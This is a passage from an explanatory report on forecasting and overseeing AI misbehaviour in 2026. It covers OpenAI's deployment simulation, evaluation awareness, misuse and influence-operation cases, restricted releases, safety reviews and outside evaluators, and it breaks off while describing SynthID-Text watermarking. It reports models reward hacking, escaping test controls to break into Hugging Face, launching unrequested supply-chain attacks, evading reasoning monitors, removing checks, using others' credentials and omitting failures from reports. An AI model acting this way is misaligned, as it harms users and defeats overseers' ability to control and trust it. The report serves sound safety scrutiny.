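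Step 5 checks the forecast against the rate the grader later finds, which isn't necessarily the true rate. If the grader misses half of all cases of some fault before release, it will probably miss half afterwards too. The forecast and the result can then agree perfectly while both are half the true rate.

The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. Early experiments with several turns did not improve the estimates much. But everything the user wrote before that reply was a response to the old model, so old conversations don't contain the different messages someone would write after a new model had flattered them for weeks.

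Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven concern content or advice that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with self-harm. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't.

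Ordinary hallucination isn't one of the 20 categories. The "fabricated facts" category counts a false statement only if the model's own reasoning indicates that it is untrue. Sycophancy in general is missing too, though the categories for encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions come close to it. OpenAI could add a category for either by writing another instruction for the grader.

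The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from its own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, and users of Codex, its coding agent. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a law firm uploads a contract.

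### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

OpenAI's existing tests, which it uses in launch decisions, consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on faults whose actual rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. The cases come from three launches and include only disallowed content, because the existing tests don't cover other kinds of fault.

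Three of the older tests' six misses were in the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to their extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change for any of the three launches, but the actual rate changed each time. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the older tests seven times, a much narrower lead than across all cases.

The simulation did not beat the even simpler method of assuming that each fault will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

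Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where it changed less. This is a fair defence, since a developer mostly wants warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so the developer can't tell which of the simulation's forecasts to set aside.

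The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

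The first forecast would have been a valuable warning that a fault was about to become three times as common. The last three forecasts all predicted a fall, but GPT-5.2's actual rates rose.

Also, not all of these forecasts were made before release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the answers. But anyone deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March set, whose lead over the older tests was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April set's lead looked much stronger until the researchers corrected an error that had handicapped the older tests, which reduced the number of categories in which the simulation did better from eight of nine to six.

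### Why the calculator forecast failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, so a user may believe the answer came from a source. The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI regards it as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

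The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone relying on it would have thought the fault had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own past conversations. Because the users' messages were the same, any difference from the actual rate had to come from the simulated setting. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. They estimate that with a perfect setting, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since addressed this.

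The method did better in an earlier test, on calculator hacking. When the researchers retrospectively simulated the launch of GPT-5.1, the automated audit found this fault, so it could have warned OpenAI before release. The researchers know of no other significant new misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and they acknowledge that finding one fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would find the next one.

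### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even a perfect simulation can find only faults that turn up in the sample. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent replies contain no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible when no case turns up, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a developer finds no cases in 100,000 replies, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to about 300 cases in ten million replies. Calculator hacking actually occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, or 3,520 cases in ten million replies, whereas the forecast implied 170.

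If the grader misses cases, the limit is higher, rising to about 6 in 100,000 if it catches only half of them. The formula also assumes that the replies are independent. If many come from the same few users, 100,000 replies provide less information than the same number of independent replies would.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers could raise that chance by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. If risky conversations were 1% of real traffic but half of the sample, each case found among them would count as one-fiftieth of a case. Oversampling doesn't help with a fault that depends on a tool the old model didn't have, since no old conversation involves that tool. OpenAI therefore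 still uses adversarial tests, in which people or programs try to make the model fail.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests, largely by their format. These tests included exam questions and requests to produce a file with a standard name.

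A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how it was being overseen. They found these in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking. The search misses anything the model does not write down.

In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes a study in which models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI suggests that the difference may depend partly on what a model thinks the test is about. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them, but its failure rate was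 a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to other programs, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

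A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. OpenAI was more cautious in a later post, acknowledging that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial, and that models are getting better at spotting them. Later models may therefore detect simulations that seemed realistic to GPT-5.4.

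### A trial with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users agreed to have their anonymised chats released in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Forecasts made from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average for three GPT-5 models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent ChatGPT data. The forecasts from these conversations were correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they were much older than the fault.

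Sheahan and Carroll report that the public data's errors were about 37 times as large for faults involving tools and long tasks as for other faults. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the results closely matched those from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal more about serious misconduct than one would expect or because Petri's scores mostly reflect common, minor faults. They also admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

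An outsider could use WildChat to compare models before or after release, but could not complete the fifth step, because only the company that runs a model has the real conversations needed to check the forecast.

### Watching a model in use

Some failures appear only when people give a model real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures. Existing tests had missed them, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

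In a case from OpenAI's post on measuring alignment, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. It would be hard to think of a test for this misunderstanding in advance.

OpenAI also lists the limits of such monitoring. Monitoring programs may miss misbehaviour, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the company from learning what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers use models differently from the public, so their findings may not apply elsewhere. Models are also hard to compare because the users and tasks change too. Replaying a fixed set of conversations avoids this last problem, so it is worth continuing after release.

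### Scams

Random samples are much less useful for finding deliberate misuse. A request to translate a friendly message into Indonesian looks harmless until the same accounts are also used to calculate how much each recipient might pay. Investigators therefore have to connect accounts, messages and websites, and they sometimes find the first clue by luck. The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling* recounts how OpenAI discovered a job scam in 2025 because one of its investigators received the scammers' text message.

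Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write promotional text and bought advertisements that led men to the messaging app Telegram. There they gave victims a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and to write status reports estimating what each victim would pay. Internal messages indicated that the group was handling hundreds of targets at once. It claimed to make thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

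Fluency is directly useful to such groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. People who have learned to distrust clumsy language can no longer rely on it to spot these messages.

### Influence campaigns and their audiences

Companies rate the reach of influence campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale. A level-two campaign stays largely within its own accounts and websites. A level-three campaign appears on several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The table lists recent cases from OpenAI and Anthropic.

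| Campaign | What the operators produced | Audience | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front organisation in Latin America (OpenAI, October 2026) | A fake think tank, forged documents and fake audio | Probably prompted public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |
| Iranian fake journalists (OpenAI, October 2026) | Nearly 100 articles under seven invented names | Published or syndicated by about a dozen outlets | 4 |
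| Comments by the same Iranian group | Social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
| Russian promotion of the International Burke Institute (OpenAI, August 2026) | Social media posts promoting a website | Few views for most posts | Low end of 3 |
| Fake local news sites (Anthropic, September 2026) | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little engagement from real readers | 2 |

The first three come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. A French advertising agency was behind the last, according to Anthropic. In *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, Shivam explains that the agency ran about 70 fake news sites and had Claude write articles in a fixed format for automatic publication. Claude could also rewrite one story for readers with different political views.

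The largest volume of text therefore reached one of the smallest audiences. The Iranian group published about one-ninetieth as many articles but persuaded existing outlets to carry them. The Russian group went further and recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the think tank published was the recruits' own research, not AI-generated text, as Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

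These cases are few and selected, but they suggest that propagandists now have less trouble producing fluent text than finding an audience. The more successful groups relied on the existing audiences of real newspapers or researchers. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's view that AI made the two groups faster and more fluent, while their methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

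The scale is less suited to scams, because a dating scam with 200 targets may be very profitable, while a propaganda post with 200 readers has probably failed.

### What outsiders can't estimate

Deployment Simulation can produce a rate because it starts with a random sample, unlike threat reports, which describe selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company has identified. OpenAI's October report did not disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

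The operators' own figures are unreliable as well. The Russian group asked ChatGPT to help it find incidents to claim credit for, even if the group had played no part in them. A company that reads such claims in a user's chats still has to look for evidence elsewhere.

Each company also sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own models. In the August case, OpenAI's models wrote social media posts but not the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. If the operators had written the posts with an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI might never have found the website.

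Outsiders also can't assume that undetected campaigns were as unsuccessful as the ones that were caught. Companies choose to publish notable cases, which probably makes the average reach look larger than it is. They may also catch careless groups more easily than competent ones, which would make the average reach look smaller. Outsiders can't tell from the published cases which effect is stronger.

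A company could estimate how much it misses by having two teams search the same accounts independently. If the first finds *a* cases, the second finds *b*, and *c* cases appear on both lists, then

total number of cases ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose one team found 40 cases, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100 cases. The teams would have found 58 different cases between them and missed 42. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the same easy cases. An outsider can't do this calculation without the full lists, but a company could publish the result without identifying any user.

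## The limited releases of 2026

Forecasts and monitoring reports are most useful to a developer that can still decide who gets a model. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each limited the release of at least one model. OpenAI had earlier held back GPT-2 and Voice Engine because their output seemed human, but by 2026 human-like text was hardly an issue. The main worries were cyber capability (a model's skill at breaking into computer systems) and unauthorised actions by models.

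These worries call for different guardrails. A developer can reduce deliberate misuse by choosing its users or blocking dangerous requests. Neither helps much when an honest customer asks for a routine repair and the model breaks into another company's server to finish the job. To prevent that, the developer has to train the model to respect limits, restrict which systems it can access and monitor what it does.

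### GPT-5.6 and its 20 partners

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners in late June, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Concern about the model's cyber capability prompted the limited release. Early access gives partners a chance to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model.

In June, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an estimate of how long a task the Sol version of GPT-5.6 could complete. METR did not consider its figures robust, and even robust figures would be of little help in judging which customers OpenAI could trust.

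The public waited only about two weeks. A software company can often fix a serious flaw in that time, but many of its customers won't have installed the fix yet.

Critics objected that the list of partners was secret. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether the early users were the organisations that most needed protection or simply large customers, and can't ask them what they found. But publishing the list would show attackers which organisations were looking for flaws and hadn't yet fixed them. That is a good reason to keep the names secret for a few weeks, but not permanently.

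The government's role in approving customers is harder to defend. Officials may know about threats that a company doesn't, but they could also favour friendly firms or exclude critics. The United States also has a voluntary review period, in which developers let the government examine a model before release. This partly answers the objection, because officials can test a model and report dangers without choosing who may buy it, although a developer in a hurry can decline the review.

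While OpenAI was limiting outside access to GPT-5.6, it had a more serious problem with a model that had no outside users. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's models escaped their controls during an internal cybersecurity test in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release it, so limiting access to approved customers could not have prevented the incident.

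### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first restrictions on GPT-6 Astra applied to its own staff. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold.

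OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in a post, *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days. OpenAI staged the release by function as well as by user. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions.

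OpenAI also offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted security specialists and researchers through a programme called Daybreak. On 5 November, OpenAI announced another model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, according to its *Safety* news page.

Vetting favours defenders who can easily prove who they are. A bank with a security department can apply, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may not know that the programme exists. Attackers may be able to get a similar model elsewhere. Organisations share much of their software, so when one vetted company finds a flaw in a popular web browser, for example, everyone can benefit from the repair. But such repairs don't fix a small hospital's own badly set up network.

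Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software so that it harms whoever installs it.

The rates don't apply directly to real use, because the targets were simulated and OpenAI runs the public version with its classifiers on. But the newer model overstepped more than four times as often. Limiting access to trustworthy users would not have helped, since the users in these runs had asked for nothing harmful. The public learned of the result more than three weeks after the rollout began.

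### Four more restricted models

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. In June Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

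Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source for product dates, counts four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public but never did. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

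| Model | What the developer did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June | Anthropic has released newer versions, most recently Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic introduced it in June, with a system card shared with Mythos 5 | Anthropic has updated it twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
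| Gemini 4 Argon | Google restricted initial access | Google has released other Gemini 4 models, most recently Neon on 18 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October | OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad test results block a launch. The decision on GPT-6.1 was a harder test of that promise than GPT-5 was, because this time the company gave up a planned release.

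### Three stages and the reviews between them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and the reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model. This closes a gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed, because a review held only before public release comes too late for a model that is already dangerous inside the company.

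During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation and must keep deciding whether to continue. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though it admits this is still an aspiration. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects the extra evidence to slow its releases.

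On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞.

Moving to internal use is a much bigger step than it sounds, because staff start using the model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security limits and how easily people can monitor it. The company also replays records of earlier coding work, the method it uses to forecast failures before release. It then uses what staff see the model do as evidence when deciding on public release.

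Before external use, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. Public users include people actively trying to cause harm, who are unlikely to be part of an employee trial.

An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or cancel the release. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

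OpenAI sets the standard, collects the evidence and decides whether the evidence meets the standard. The company knows its models best and can act within hours, faster than any outside regulator could. But its reviewers also know how much a missed launch would cost. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegation yet.

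### Mixed results for GPT-6.2

The results for GPT-6.2 show how much discretion the reviewers have. OpenAI rated both versions Critical for cyber capability and High for biological and chemical capability, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the system card at length. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released externally with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better models.

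On most alignment tests, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Early versions were also easier to talk into breaking the rules, so OpenAI changed when the models refuse risky requests, which partly fixed this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

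OpenAI released the models anyway, so a user who gives GPT-6.2 a task may get a fluent report that leaves out what went wrong. This fault matters more to most people than the cyber ratings do.

Judging a model against the previous release also makes a launch easier to justify. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding in *How we measure alignment* that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

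According to the same post, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 would get around restrictions, mislead users, take improper actions, follow unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the company's rules for model behaviour. None of these tests concerns whether the model's text sounds human.

OpenAI also has AI agents search for faults that its fixed tests miss. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's passwords or similar credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI hopes to make these searches a core part of its safety cases. But its launch decisions combine so many kinds of evidence that outsiders can't easily tell which result, if any, would have stopped the launch of GPT-6.2.

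### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published a long essay on slowing down AI development. The company had both paused its releases and delayed training its next model, though news reports disagreed about which it had done. The six-week figure in the headlines refers only to the training delay.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

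The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces in full the separate passage on training. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

| Decision | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
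| Pause general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Until they improve |
| Limit staff use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No dates given |
| Delay pretraining of the next model | Security of the weights, better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | A first step towards a limit on AI systems improving AI | 14 days for each model, as an experiment |

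Nolan (2026) headlines her article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* but then describes the training delay. Johnson applies the six weeks to the release, although the passage he quotes gives no end date. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, leads with the training delay and mentions the paused launches further down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* present the two decisions most clearly, reporting them separately.

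A model that begins pretraining in January won't be ready to sell for some time, so delaying its training takes nothing off the market in December. But the release pause can keep a finished model from customers now.

Anthropic did not stop developing or selling AI. Business Today notes that smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay, so the release pause either began later or didn't cover them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

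### What the delay costs

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay came out, which looks awkward for a company claiming to make a sacrifice. The essay's effect on the price is unknown because, as Tech Trenches points out, an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

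Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, so outsiders can't check that it moved. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Amodei is less likely to have invented the delay for publicity. But Anthropic might have spent those weeks on other work anyway, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests.

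Anthropic appears to be spending real resources on safety. Amodei reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. According to Business Today, it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures also come from Anthropic, but employees would probably notice if the staffing claim were false.

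Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of the measures using an AI Futures Project model of AI progress. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule while AI took over more and more research, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay it by about two months. All these estimates are very uncertain and depend on how much of the research AI systems end up doing.

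The estimate of two or three days measures how much the delay slowed progress, but Amodei said the purpose was to protect the weights and improve alignment. If six weeks of work prevents the theft of one dangerous model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it didn't slow Anthropic's research at all. The estimate is a better argument against the claim that the delay seriously slows AI development than against the delay itself.

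Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercial pressure discourages any one company from pausing longer, and Johnson reads the essay as a sign that Anthropic won't wait while competitors overtake it. Google released Neon less than two weeks before the essay.

### Who should be able to block a release

In response to this pressure, Amodei proposes a law that would apply to every frontier developer. It would let the government block a model's training, internal use or public release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Johnson reports that Amodei suggests letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

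This would address some of the criticism of the GPT-5.6 release. In June the government made a request to one company, but under this proposal it would have to act under a public rule that companies and voters could challenge. The rule would not guarantee good decisions. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also fears that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from new competitors.

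Lifland supports the power to block releases despite "many huge problems", because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. He doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, since nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. Lifland would instead cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which doesn't require judging whether a model is safe.

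The caps would be a clumsy way to handle an ordinary release, since they would also slow harmless research. But compliance with them is hard to misjudge, because an inspector only has to establish how much computing power a company used. Misleading test results, by contrast, may lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's outside evaluators

Using outside evaluators could reduce the problem of companies judging themselves, and it would not give the government control over releases. In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same at his company. Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson.

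On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in another article.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some of them published |
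| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The four can see things the public can't, including unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. If they find that OpenAI's tests missed a fault, the company will find it harder to claim that the tests justify a release.

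Apollo's terms protect its independence in some respects. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

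This access falls far short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning would hardly feel free to do so under these conditions.

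OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. There are good reasons for some limits. Slack messages contain personal and commercial information, and each additional person with access to a model's weights or code could leak them. Both concerns were equally valid when Altman made the pledge in September.

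Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, and OpenAI accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. The dispute gives them a reason to criticize the company, but because of it, current employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

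The narrow scope may matter more than the missing messages. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but got a single training run instead. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could therefore find that a test works well without learning whether managers acted on its result, which was in dispute after the GPT-4o update.

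Transluce may learn more about this question in early 2027, when it hopes to spend about eight weeks on a second assessment. OpenAI intends to give it information then about how test results influence release decisions.

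## Marking and detecting machine-made text

A careful release decision doesn't help a reader tell whether a model wrote a particular page of text. To make this easier, a developer can add a watermark while the model writes. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers can't see but a program with the right key can find. Without a watermark, a detector has to estimate the text's origin from the text alone. China, the European Union and California now require companies to mark some of what their models produce, though California's law doesn't cover text.

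### How SynthID-Text marks a text

Google built SynthID-Text for its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a method that leaves the model's probabilities for the next token alone and changes only how the software picks from them. If each token is a whole word, it works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four words to produce a number called a seed. The same key and the same four words always give the same seed.
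2. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary, with a separate score for each round of a tournament. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin flips.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may turn up more than once.
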